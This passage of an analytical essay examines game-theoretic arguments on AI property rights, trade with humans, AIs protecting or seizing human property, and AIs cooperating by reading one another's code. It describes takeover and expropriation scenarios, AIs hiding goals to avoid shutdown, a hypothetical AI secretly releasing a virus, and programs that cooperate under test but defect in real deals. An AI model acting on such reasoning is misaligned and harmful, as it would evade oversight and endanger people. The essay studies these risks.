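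A contract not to go to war would be useless, since the winner would control the courts or there would be none left. But a court can enforce a sale of computing time. Salib and Goldstein's idea is that many small sales, each enforceable, could together be worth more than victory. Each trade gives both sides 3, so after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, just over the 5,000 from a successful attack. The game then becomes a stag hunt:

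| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein's calculation leaves out discounting, which can make even an endless series of trades worth less than an attack. They write that including it would generally just mean more trades. But if δ is the discount factor per trade, an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which is 30 at a δ of 0.9 and 3,000 at 0.999. It exceeds the 5,000 that a side could win by attacking only when δ is above 0.9994. The speed of trade therefore matters more than the number of trades. If the discount factor is 0.9 per year, each side has to gain at least 500 from trade every year. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, so this might be achievable.

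The model also sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if the attack erased everything it had earned before. If an attacker could keep its earlier profits, it would weigh an attack only against future trade, and peace would last only as long as both sides expected that trade to be worth more.

Trade must also be worth well over 5,000. If it is worth 5,001, a side should trade only if it is at least 99.9 percent sure that the other will. An even chance is enough if trade is worth 6,000, and a one-in-six chance is enough if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein are right that the good equilibrium would be risk-dominant if trade were worth far more than conquest.

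Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite Saumitra Jha's finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favored peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. However, Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914, and Salib and Goldstein list the First World War as a possible example of a war driven by fear of a rising power.

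### How long people would have something to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if people had nothing to offer. AI systems could still buy land and other resources from people, but once they had bought what they wanted, peace would depend on the value of human work.

Their answer to the objection about copying depends on which resource AI systems run short of. Suppose an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is short of chips. It might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need advanced chips to live, which leaves more chips for finding primes. If it were short of energy, feeding and housing people would use up energy it needed. It would do better to take over the world's power supply and, as they put it, "let humans starve in the dark".

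This argument is better than the usual appeal to comparative advantage because it includes the condition under which it fails. An AI gains by keeping a person only if the chips it saves by hiring that person are worth more to it than the land, food and energy the person uses. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI might end an energy shortage by developing fusion power. But it might also end a chip shortage by building more factories, and people would then be safe only if the remaining shortage happened to be of something they didn't need.

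They also hope that AI systems would tell people which skills the systems would buy, and might even invest in improving those skills. The law could also forbid AI systems to improve at certain tasks that people still do better. This would preserve some jobs, but people would give up the benefits of better AI at those tasks, and someone would have to enforce the ban.

If both sides knew when human work would lose its value, peace could break down long before then. Near the end, the remaining trade would be worth less than an attack, so each side would want to attack first. Each would expect this and have reason to attack a little earlier, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier point, back to the present. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation in their model requires a game with no fixed end. An uncertain end would be less harmful, since it would act like a lower discount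 factor.

### Growing power and promises that people could break

An AI with property rights could buy computing power, influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference for weak systems, which people could control anyway, or for extremely strong ones, which no law could restrain. For systems in between, they argue, conflict would happen without rights, so at worst rights would only delay it.

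They concede that a delay could be disastrous if the AI used the time to become unbeatable. To reduce that danger, they would deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely, to improve themselves, or to keep their activities private. They would also attach duties to the rights, such as letting regulators monitor how an AI uses its computing power. An AI with property has something to lose, so fines could deter it. The fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, because it might not yet have harmed anyone. People could also discourage an attack by preparing an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips, which AI systems need more than people do.

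The claim that rights can't make conflict more likely holds only if conflict is nearly certain without them. Salib and Goldstein note that relations without rights could resemble a stag hunt. In that case, peace might have been possible anyway, and giving an AI the means to grow quickly could destroy that peace.

They also argue that trade avoids the problem of the weakening side, because it makes both sides richer. In the earlier example, the weakening side would accept peace if trade gave it another 8.4 every round. But the rising side would have to let it keep those gains even after becoming strong enough to take them, and more wealth doesn't make a promise to do so believable.

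AI systems would have similar doubts about people. Salib and Goldstein point out that governments seldom tax foreign companies or noncitizens, neither of which can vote, into ruin, because the country benefits from their business. But they also cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent even though this damaged the country's trade and made foreign merchants reluctant to do business there.

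One proposal is to grant AI systems rights early, while they are still weak. People could keep all the profits from a weak system's work, so sharing them with the system would be an expensive way to show that they meant to cooperate. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) also favors a mutually beneficial contract, arguing that threatening AI systems with deletion encourages them to hide their real goals.

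Salib and Goldstein weaken this answer when they discuss the risk of acting too soon. They write that if AI systems did something frightening, people would probably unite against them, and that the rights wouldn't prevent this. That may reassure people, but it gives AI systems less reason to trust the offer. The rights could still be worth having if people would withdraw them only from an AI that attacked them. But Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AI systems as one player. If there are many, a system that has kept every contract could lose its rights because of something another system did.

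## Whether AIs would protect human property to protect their own

When there are many AI systems, each could lose property to the others. Some writers think this risk would protect people's property too, because an AI that helped rob humans would help make robbery normal and might be the next victim.

### From shared laws to shared fears

Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in "Prefer Law to Values", a short 2009 essay. He thought people could live well for a long time among far more capable robots if the robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as they used among themselves. He thought this was the main point, and that it was missed both by his students, most of whom wanted weak, short-lived robots, and by the experts he met at a workshop, who wanted robots with the right values. He compared people in that future to retirees choosing a country, who want to be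 safe from theft and don't study how its inhabitants answer surveys about values.

The later debate is mostly about that condition. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post from December 2024, Matthew Barnett predicted that AI agents with goals of their own will appear before any of them could take over the world. Under current law, an AI's owners can change it or shut it down at any time, so it has reason to hide its goals or escape. Barnett would let AIs own property and make contracts, while keeping some controls on them. An AI that wanted only paperclips would then do better to earn money and buy them than to steal, because it couldn't get any more after people caught it and switched it off.

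One commenter replied that AIs would look for ways around whatever legal limits people set. Suppose an AI could double its wealth by secretly releasing a virus that killed the slow humans it worked with, and had a 40 percent chance of getting caught and losing everything. On average, it would end up with 1.2 times its original wealth, so it would release the virus. The commenter also argued that human law works because all but about 1 percent of people want to follow the norms around them. Every AI might be like that 1 percent, including those that served as police and judges.

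Barnett answered that people respect property because doing so proved useful, not because they were born that way. He added that people protect the old partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and that today's AIs might likewise protect less capable agents because newer AIs will one day surpass them.

Guive Assadi bases a full argument on this idea in *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026). He asks why the other 49 states don't seize everything in Alaska, worth roughly $1 trillion by his estimate, when they have enough votes to change the Constitution and could easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that every other owner in the country would fear being next. People would work and invest less, leaving the thieves little to buy with what they had taken. Assadi argues that AIs that owned property would face the same danger if they robbed people. Unlike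 Salib and Goldstein's argument for AI rights, his doesn't require people to have anything to sell.

### How much fear it would take

Suppose AIs own 90 percent of the world's wealth and people own 10 percent. If the AIs seized the human share and spent it at once, they would gain 10 percent of the world's wealth and put their own 90 percent at risk. They would refrain only if the seizure raised their chance of losing everything by more than 10/90, or about 11 percentage points. They would be equally deterred if the seizure were sure to cut the value of their own property by 11 percent because frightened AIs stopped investing.

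The threshold depends on how much people own:

| Human share of wealth | Extra risk of total loss needed to deter the AIs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 points |
| 25% | 33 points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 1% | 1 point |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points |

People would therefore be safer from theft if they owned a smaller share of total wealth. Alaska holds less than 1 percent of American wealth, so even a slight fear of the consequences should deter others from taking it. Barnett makes a similar point about hunter-gatherers, who are easy to harm but rarely obstruct what others want to do.

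This calculation treats the AIs as a single group that bears the whole cost of its actions, but an AI that stole alone would bear only part of the cost. If nine AIs owned 10 each and one of them could take humanity's 10, it would double its wealth while risking only its own 10. Only the certainty of losing that 10 would deter it, and the other eight would bear most of the damage to confidence. Keeping property secure is therefore a collective-action problem for AIs as well. Like the merchants in a guild, they would have to punish members who defected. Assadi suggests that they would police one another for this reason.

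Daniel Filan, the interviewer in the podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, worried about what would happen if the policing failed even once. He imagined that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of robbing people, and that once one has done it, the rest have less reason to hold back. If the AIs act independently, the chance that at least one robs people is 39 percent with 100 AIs and 92 percent with 500. Assadi agreed that this was concerning.

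### Would an AI expect to be next?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't think AIs would see the taking of human property as a threat to their own. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he is a thief. Two AIs could respect each other's property while taking human property. They would have a strong motive to take it, because human law assigns almost everything on Earth to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a city where mice legally own most of the property and make the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it. The law might require the human residents to obey, but nobody would expect the arrangement to last.

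An AI will never become human, just as a farmer will never become a hen, but it may well become useless. Filan suggested that AIs could spare everyone who does useful work and rob everyone who doesn't. Assadi replied that each AI will stop being useful once better ones replace it. It will still own what it has saved, so a rule that let AIs rob the useless would be bad for any AI that expected to outlive its usefulness.

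Filan then asked about AIs so good that nobody could improve on them. Assadi answered that usefulness also depends on fashions and ways of organizing work, which may keep changing after engineering has reached its limits. Even AIs that never became obsolete might need weaker ones. If the best AIs did 60 percent of the world's work and robbed people, the weaker AIs doing the rest might go on strike or demand higher pay.

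Filan pointed out that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, which human conquerors can't do. Assadi thought that threatened AIs might wreck their own hardware first, and that small, cheap models may always be better for simple jobs. Filan's objection is still serious, because a strike is much less of a threat to an AI that can replace its workers with copies of itself.

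They also disagreed about animals. Assadi borrows an argument from the researcher Katja Grace, who says that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if we could explain the job and the pay. Unlike ants, AIs can talk to people. Assadi also argues that a huge gap in sophistication doesn't prevent peaceful dealings, since Amazon doesn't rob the man who sells ice cream on the beach. But Amazon is subject to a government that would punish it for robbing him.

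As a counterexample, Filan pointed out that people could stop killing pigs to set a good example for future AIs, yet hardly anyone does. Assadi replied that pigs don't reciprocate, and that most people have never considered how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know from the start that more capable successors are coming.

### Two rules that could both last

Whether AIs would learn from how other AIs treat humans depends on which rule they expect their successors to follow. Suppose each generation of AIs works, then becomes obsolete and lives off its savings. The current generation could take 10 from people and 20 from the obsolete AIs, and expects to retire with 90.

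Under a wide rule, the next generation spares only those who have robbed nobody. An AI generation that robs everyone gains 30 now and loses 90 later, so it robs nobody if it gives its retirement at least a third as much weight as the present. Under a narrow rule, the next generation spares those who have robbed no AIs. The current generation can then take the 10 from people without losing anything later, and it still won't rob the older AIs if it gives its retirement at least 22 percent as much weight as the present.

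Either rule can last as long as each generation of AIs expects the next to follow it. Assadi is therefore right that AIs could have selfish reasons to protect human property, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AIs could protect only one another. But both rules would fail if everyone knew which generation would be the last. That generation would have no successors to fear, so it would have no selfish reason to follow the rule. The generation before it would expect this and stop following the rule too, and so on back to the first. Trade between people and AIs would fail in the same way if both sides knew when human work would lose its value.

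The wide rule has the advantage of already being in place. If nine AIs own 10 each and succeed in switching to the narrow rule together, each gains about 1.1 from humanity's 10. If the attempt fails and the others punish the participants, each participant could lose its own 10. Joining is worthwhile only for an AI that is at least 90 percent sure of success. If people owned 1 percent of the world's wealth, the AI would have to be 99 percent sure.

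The AIs might then be stuck with the wide rule even if all of them would prefer the narrow one. That would be a coordination failure in the strict sense, and human safety would depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to be good at avoiding such failures, partly because the AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds.

One participant in a forum debate argued that the line between AIs and humans is clear enough for AIs to unite against people without turning on one another. Another replied that alliances often cross such lines, noting that in the world wars Germans fought the English, who were barely different from them, and both sides sought allies among peoples much less like themselves.

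Assadi expects future conflicts to involve mixed groups of humans and AIs, or rival groups of AIs. Mixed ownership would help protect human property, because it is hard to rob a company's human shareholders without alarming the AIs that own shares in it or lend it money. He also argues that denying AIs rights would make the division between AIs and humans matter more. Slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people, as when Haiti's first ruler ordered the killing of the French in 1804.

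Assadi's argument works only if there are many AIs of different abilities, because a single AI that suddenly surpassed everyone else would have no other owners to alarm. He puts the chance of such a sudden leap, driven by AI improving its own software, at 5 to 10 percent. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10 percent even if AIs have property rights, and at perhaps twice that if they don't. These figures are guesses, but they imply that he expects property rights to reduce the danger, not remove it.

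### Why anyone would build AIs that keep their wages

Companies might stop building AIs if the AIs could keep everything they earned. Assadi sees this as an advantage, because a company could recover its costs only by training AIs that willingly paid it back. A company that builds a dangerous AI now bears only part of the risk, as slaveholders did when they put their neighbors in danger of a revolt. The company would have more reason to get its AIs' values right if its income depended on their goodwill.

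Filan objected that a company able to make an AI hand over its wages could probably also make it respect human property. Assadi accepted that his proposal would be pointless if this ability lasted forever. But he expected AIs' values to drift as people and other AIs copied and modified them, and he wanted a property system in place before that happened. As a compromise, the law could give the company a fixed share of its AIs' earnings.

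The proposal could also help AIs gain power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that giving AIs more freedom might speed up gradual disempowerment or make a coordinated takeover much easier, because the AIs would start from a stronger position.

### What the historical cases support

Assadi's main example of a collapse in property rights is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalized industry, requisitioned food from peasants and banned private trade. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent, and the combined population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 percent. The seizures explain only part of the collapse, because Russia was also fighting a civil war under a foreign blockade. The episode is good evidence that robbing producers is ruinous. But it is weak evidence about what would happen to AIs that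 robbed people who produced nothing, because the people the Bolsheviks robbed produced the country's food and goods.

The removal of Native Americans from their land is closer to what Assadi's critics fear, but he argues that it was a mistake even from a selfish point of view. Thomas Jefferson had wanted tribes to take up modern farming, which would let them live on perhaps a tenth of their land, and to trade the rest for tools and training. Andrew Jackson abandoned that approach and expelled the Cherokee and others. According to Assadi, tribes farther west then had no reason to trust American promises, which made later wars worse.

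That was a real disadvantage, but the mistrust came from other likely victims. Assadi's argument about AIs requires those who take the property to start fearing one another, and white Americans showed little sign of that. Georgia gave Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery, and settlers went on buying land and planting cotton.

The Cherokee were also partly inside the American legal system, which is where Assadi hopes people and AIs will protect each other. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted a constitution modeled on the American one. But they had little access to the courts. Georgia barred them from testifying against white people, and in 1831 the Supreme Court ruled that the Cherokee Nation could not sue there as a foreign state. In 1832, in a case brought by a white missionary, the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the federal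 government still drove most of the Cherokee out in 1838. Even Jefferson's policy, which Assadi considers economically rational though not necessarily just, involved what he calls a "semi-coerced sale" of most of their land. If AIs treated people that way, people would survive but lose most of what they own.

Assadi argues that total expropriation after a conquest is rare. The royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands throughout British rule in India, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. He also tells a story in which the Mongols planned to turn northern China into pasture until an adviser persuaded them to tax its inhabitants instead. These cases are better evidence for the stationary bandit theory than for fear of being expropriated next. The conquerors spared people who could pay taxes or help to govern, and Assadi himself says that the Spanish kept the Aztec nobles because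 it made Mexico easier to run.

Assadi accepts Tasmania as the clearest case of rational total expropriation. British colonists killed many of the island's people in the early nineteenth century and moved most of the survivors to a settlement on Flinders Island, where many of them died. He attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and to the lack of any Tasmanian authority that could negotiate. The second explanation is doubtful, because in the early 1830s a colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the survivors to leave by making promises that the government didn't keep. An Aboriginal community descended from the Tasmanians still lives in Tasmania.

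American slavery is the strongest evidence for the narrow rule. A participant in the forum debate pointed out that it lasted from the 1700s to the mid-1800s in a society that otherwise had secure property and the rule of law. White Americans could deny others any rights without fearing for their own, because they knew that nobody would reclassify them as slaves.

The American cases suggest that robbing a group is safe when the robbers could never become members of it. AIs could never become human, but they could become obsolete. They therefore have good reason to be afraid if people lose their property for being useless, and much less reason if people lose it for being human. An AI deciding whether to rob people would have to guess which of these explanations its successors would accept.

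### Living off capital

Suppose AIs do respect human property, and people whose work nobody needs live off what they own. In "Capital in the 22nd Century", Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that inequality between people would then grow without limit, as the most successful investors gained an ever larger share of the world's wealth. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* that this assumes AIs won't own much. If the law lets AIs own capital, as Assadi proposes, they will end up with nearly all of it, even if everyone respects human property.

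Beren Millidge compares people in this position to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost most of their relative power within 100 to 200 years, often without violence, although they had started out controlling much of the government and most of the capital, which industry needed in huge amounts. The best returns came from factories and railways rather than land. Landowners couldn't tell how much a factory would earn on a given site, so they couldn't charge its owner a rent that captured all the profit. Successful industrialists then reinvested their profits and needed less and less outside money.

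Index funds don't fully solve this problem, because they leave out most new companies, where much of the growth occurs. Shareholders also have limited control over managers, who know far more about the business. Millidge expects both problems to be worse when AIs found and run the companies.

Even a small leak of profits matters if the economy grows enough. Suppose people own everything at first, and the economy then doubles ten times, which makes it about 1,000 times as large. The result depends on how much of the growth in their own capital they manage to keep:

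| Part of the growth that people keep | Their final share of all wealth | Growth in their own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 974-fold |
| 90% | 60% | 613-fold |
| 50% | 6% | 58-fold |

Millidge thinks today's owners probably keep less than half. As in the last row, people could become much richer while losing nearly all their economic power, and he considers this a likely result of peaceful growth. Their small share would also make them less tempting to rob. If people held 6 percent, an extra 6-point risk of total loss would deter the AIs. But Millidge's remedy is the opposite of Assadi's. He would prevent AIs from forming independent populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves.

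Rudolf Laine expects existing owners to do better. Talent is difficult to buy today because gifted people are rare, hard to identify and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. Once AI can do any job, anyone with enough money can run copies of the best AI worker. People who are rich when that happens could keep their lead permanently, because nobody could overtake them by working harder or having better ideas. Laine's prediction fits a legal system in which AIs can't own property, so the gains go to whichever humans own the machines. Millidge's fits one in which AIs can own property and may become the new industrialists.

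Secure property rights also don't help people who own very little. Without wages, they would depend on charity or on taxes paid by owners. Owners might be able to afford this if AI makes the world rich enough. By Laine's calculation, the wealth of American billionaires would have to double 16 times before 1 percent of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. But recipients would have little leverage if the owners stopped paying.

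### Losing property without theft

AIs could also lawfully take what people own. One critic in the forum debate imagined 8 billion people living among 8 trillion AIs that do all the useful work. If the AIs could vote, people would have about one vote in a thousand. Assadi proposes giving AIs only economic rights, but AIs that owned most of the economy could influence governments without voting.

A land tax might be enough to force people out of their homes. Suppose a retired couple receives $50,000 a year from investments and lives on land that an AI would rent for $200,000 a year to hold servers. A tax of half the land's rental value would cost them $100,000 a year, so they would have to leave. Defenders of property rights reply that people could hold shares that grow with the economy, and that taxes may rise more slowly than the value of those shares. That would protect people with large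 investments, but not those whose main asset is a home. Even without a tax, AIs could cause hunger by buying farmland for other uses until many people couldn't afford food.

Changing the law would also be safer for AIs than joining a seizure. An AI that joins a seizure risks punishment if too few others do, which is why it would need to be 90 percent sure of success. It would usually risk nothing by supporting a new tax, even if the proposal failed.

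An obsolete AI living off its savings might oppose a tax on all capital, because it would pay too. But it would have no such reason to oppose a heavy tax on homes or farmland, because it doesn't need a house or food.

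## Whether AIs could cooperate without human institutions

Assadi's argument depends on AIs being unsure what other AIs will do. People are similarly unsure of one another because they can't see each other's intentions or force their future selves to keep a promise, so they rely on courts, records and deposits. But anyone who has a program's code can read and test it before making a deal. If AIs could read and test each other's code, they might cooperate without any law that also covers people.

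### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which players submit computer programs to play for them, and each program can read the others before it acts. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could gain by submitting a different one.

Suppose both developers in the first prisoner's dilemma table submit this program:

- If the other program is identical to this one, test longer.
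- Otherwise, release early.

Each developer then gets a payoff of 3. A developer that submits any other program gets at most 1, because the other developer's program doesn't find a copy of itself, so it releases early. Testing longer is therefore an equilibrium even if the developers meet only once.

The punishment for cheating comes in the same round, so AIs using such programs could trust each other even in a final deal, when they have no future trade to lose.

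*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that ordinary contracts are also conditional, since each side promises to perform only if the other does. A contract usually needs a court to enforce it, but these programs need only a computer that runs them faithfully.

Tennenholtz also proved that the folk theorem for repeated games carries over to programs that play only once but can read each other's code. Such programs can sustain very unfair bargains as well as fair ones, so reading code can make a bargain hold but doesn't determine which bargain the players reach.

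Cooperating only with exact copies is also fragile. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), adding a comment to one program is enough to make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. If two developers wrote the same rule in different programming languages, their programs would also defect.

A program could instead run the other program to see what it would do. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study this approach in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. It treats two programs alike if they act alike. But two programs that each run the other may never finish. One solution is for each program to cooperate without running the other in a random share of cases, say 5 percent. The chain of simulations then ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each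 earlier one copies that choice.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a program called FairBot that looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as its logic proves only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

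A FairBot is a program that cooperates only if it can first prove that the other program will. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, provided they can search through long enough proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. About 95 percent predicted that the programs would run out of time and defect.

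Two FairBots cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a system of logic can prove that if a certain claim has a proof, then the claim is true. According to the theorem, the system can then prove the claim itself. For two FairBots, the claim is that both will cooperate. The condition holds because a proof that both will cooperate makes them do so.

The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself, and logicians have a standard way of writing such sentences. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, both programs will cooperate."

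1. Suppose L has a proof. The programs can check that proof, so they can also prove that L has one.
2. From L and the fact that L has a proof, they can prove that both will cooperate.
3. Finding that proof makes them cooperate. So if L has a proof, both cooperate. This is what L states, so the reasoning so far is a proof of L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The same argument doesn't show that they defect, because neither program is looking for a proof of defection.

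Two programs will defect against each other if each cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. This rule sounds friendlier, but the argument now works in reverse. When a program with this rule meets the more suspicious one, it cooperates while the other defects, a result that *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) proves for one system of logic. Critch and his co-authors conclude that human organizations that get along by giving each other the benefit of the doubt should change their policies before showing each other how they work.

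Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-off prisoner's dilemmas, and answered "no, not yet". Their agents exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impractically long searches for proofs. Critch and colleagues reply that programs could save time by trying likely proofs first, starting with the one that makes them cooperate.

### Joint successors and mergers

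In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs that can't read each other's code could oversee the construction of a third that both can read and trust to represent them. The AIs might also redesign themselves to be easier to check, or fuse into one mind.

If two AIs create a new AI only to enforce an agreement between them, they can keep their property and goals, but the enforcer has to be strong enough to punish either of them. If the new AI replaces them, each must hand over what it controls and be sure the other does the same. A complete merger would leave neither AI to break the deal later, which would remove the commitment problem that can lead a side to attack when it is losing power.

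Before they merge, however, the AIs have to agree on how much weight to give each one's goals. Suppose two AIs control 100 factories between them. A war would destroy 20, and the first AI would have a 60 percent chance of winning the rest. Fighting is worth 48 factories to the first AI and 32 to the second. If they merged and shared the 20 saved factories equally, they would get 58 and 42. If they divided all 100 in proportion to their chances of winning, they would get 60 and 40. Either rule would leave both AIs at least 8 factories better off than war. But if each insists on the rule that favors it, the first claims 60 factories and the second claims 42, and the deal fails because there are only 100.

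The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, because AIs would also have to bargain over which bargaining rule to use. It suggests that developers might agree on a rule more easily than their AI systems would, since developers don't yet know which rule would favor them. The AIs might still reason their way to a compromise, especially if the alternative were a ruinous war.

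Building the new AI is also risky. Assadi points out that one side could hide a flaw in a jointly built system, and that a less skilled partner might not find it.

### Showing one program and running another

Today's AI systems are mostly neural networks, whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having language models write their strategies as readable programs. An AI could likewise let a short program make a deal on its behalf. It would then have to prove that the program, not the AI, controlled whatever the AI had promised to hand over.

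*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) explains that a digital signature shows who controls a cryptographic key but not which code or model is running. The paper proposes that agents prove at startup that their code and settings match a registered version. They would need to update the registration whenever their model, tools or instructions changed. Cryptography can also show that a particular neural network produced a particular output, but *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes heavy overheads for some of the calculations.

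Duclaux and colleagues prove that if players can always change what their programs do without changing what others see, program equilibria lead to the same results as ordinary equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides then defect. Testing a program doesn't necessarily help, because an AI that can tell a test from a real deal can cooperate in the test and defect in the real deal.

Inspection doesn't have to be perfect, however. Suppose it catches a disguised defector with probability d, and the other side then defects too. In the notation used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, cheating is worth (1 − d)T + dP on average and honest cooperation is worth R. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

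**d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

This is the same threshold as for the discount factor in the repeated game. With the payoffs in the first table, inspection has to catch only half of all cheats. If successful cheating were worth 100 instead of 5, inspection would have to catch 98 percent. AIs might therefore be able to rely on inspection for routine trade long before they could rely on it for disarmament.

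### When both sides have secrets

Even if AIs could see that a deal would be kept, they might not reach one. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information can prevent two rational parties from making a deal that would benefit both.

Suppose one AI owns chips that are worth either 0 or 90 to it, and a second AI values them at either 10 or 100. Each knows only its own value, and the four combinations are equally likely. A sale would be worthwhile in three of them, with gains of 100, 10 and 10. The average gain over all four cases is 30.

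To make every worthwhile sale happen, the rules must let a buyer that values the chips at 10 buy them for no more than 10. But a buyer that values them at 100 could then pretend to value them at 10. It would get the chips only half the time, but would gain at least 90 when it did, so it will tell the truth only if it expects to gain at least 45 on average by doing so. For the same reason, a seller that values the chips at 0 must also expect to gain at least 45. The buyer values the chips at 100 half the time, and the seller values them at 0 half the time, so together they need at least 45 on average, but trade creates only 30 on average.

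Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that this problem is unavoidable when the buyer's and seller's possible values are spread over overlapping ranges. No voluntary arrangement can then guarantee every worthwhile sale unless an outsider adds money. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best arrangement allows a sale only when the buyer's value for the chips exceeds the seller's by at least 25. It misses 44 percent of the worthwhile sales but only 16 percent of the possible gains, because the missed sales are the least valuable.

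AIs could avoid this result if they could read each other's values. But an AI might not want to reveal how badly it needs something or how weak its defenses are. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* studies programs that can disclose private information conditionally, so that an AI need not reveal it without getting something in return.

Assadi reasonably cites private information as a reason to expect that AIs won't coordinate perfectly. But this doesn't show that they would need human institutions, because a court that can't see the parties' values has the same problem. In the example, an outsider would have to add at least 15 per negotiation on average.

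### Experiments with visible code

Reading an opponent's code used to have little practical value. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's source code, but the top three played randomly without using it.

Language models are much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. This tests whether models understand unfamiliar code, which may be easier than finding a trap that another AI has hidden on purpose.

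They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Some copies were told to maximize their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. After each match, each copy could read its opponent's program and rewrite its own. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the copies soon settled on simple rules such as repeating the opponent's last move. Their programs read the opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. The cooperation may therefore have come more from repeated play than from the programs' ability to read each other's code.

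Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kinds of agent would spread if the more successful ones multiplied. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, players collected colored coins on a grid, and a player who took the other's coin gained less than the other lost. Agents that simply maximized their score took over in this game.

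Glass used written strategies instead of code. For each pair of strategies, a language model read both and decided whether the first player would share 60 units equally or keep them all. The winner among nine strategies shared only with those that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping everything came last. But the model carried out every strategy as written, so no player could promise one thing and do another.

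In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues where more successful programs spread, programs that could fully read each other nearly always ended up cooperating. They generally cooperated less when they had less information.

AIs may also cooperate because they think alike. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent. Some models treated the similarity score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. With the payoffs in the first table, cooperating then looks better when the score is above 71 percent. Many philosophers reject this reasoning because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

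Cooperation based on similarity can also go badly wrong. Some models cooperated even when the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses. When models judged their own similarity to others, they could greatly overestimate it. Another AI could exploit this trust by pretending to be similar.

### What this would mean for people

The better these methods work, the less AIs need shared law to deal safely with one another. If an AI could check directly whether another AI would rob it, it wouldn't have to judge the other by how it treats people, so a program that robbed only people would pass the check.

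The methods could also help AIs overcome a coordination failure that might otherwise protect human property. In the earlier example, an AI would join the others in robbing people only if it was at least 90 percent sure that the attempt would succeed. If each AI could submit a program that joined only when enough others did, none would run the risk of acting alone.

People would find it hard to make such agreements, because they can't read an AI's code or offer their own minds for inspection. An AI might therefore expect them to behave the same way whatever its code says. Barasz and colleagues designed their program PrudentBot to defect against anyone who cooperates unconditionally. They argue that people do the same when they stay at home with a cold, instead of spreading the virus to reward it for not making them sicker.

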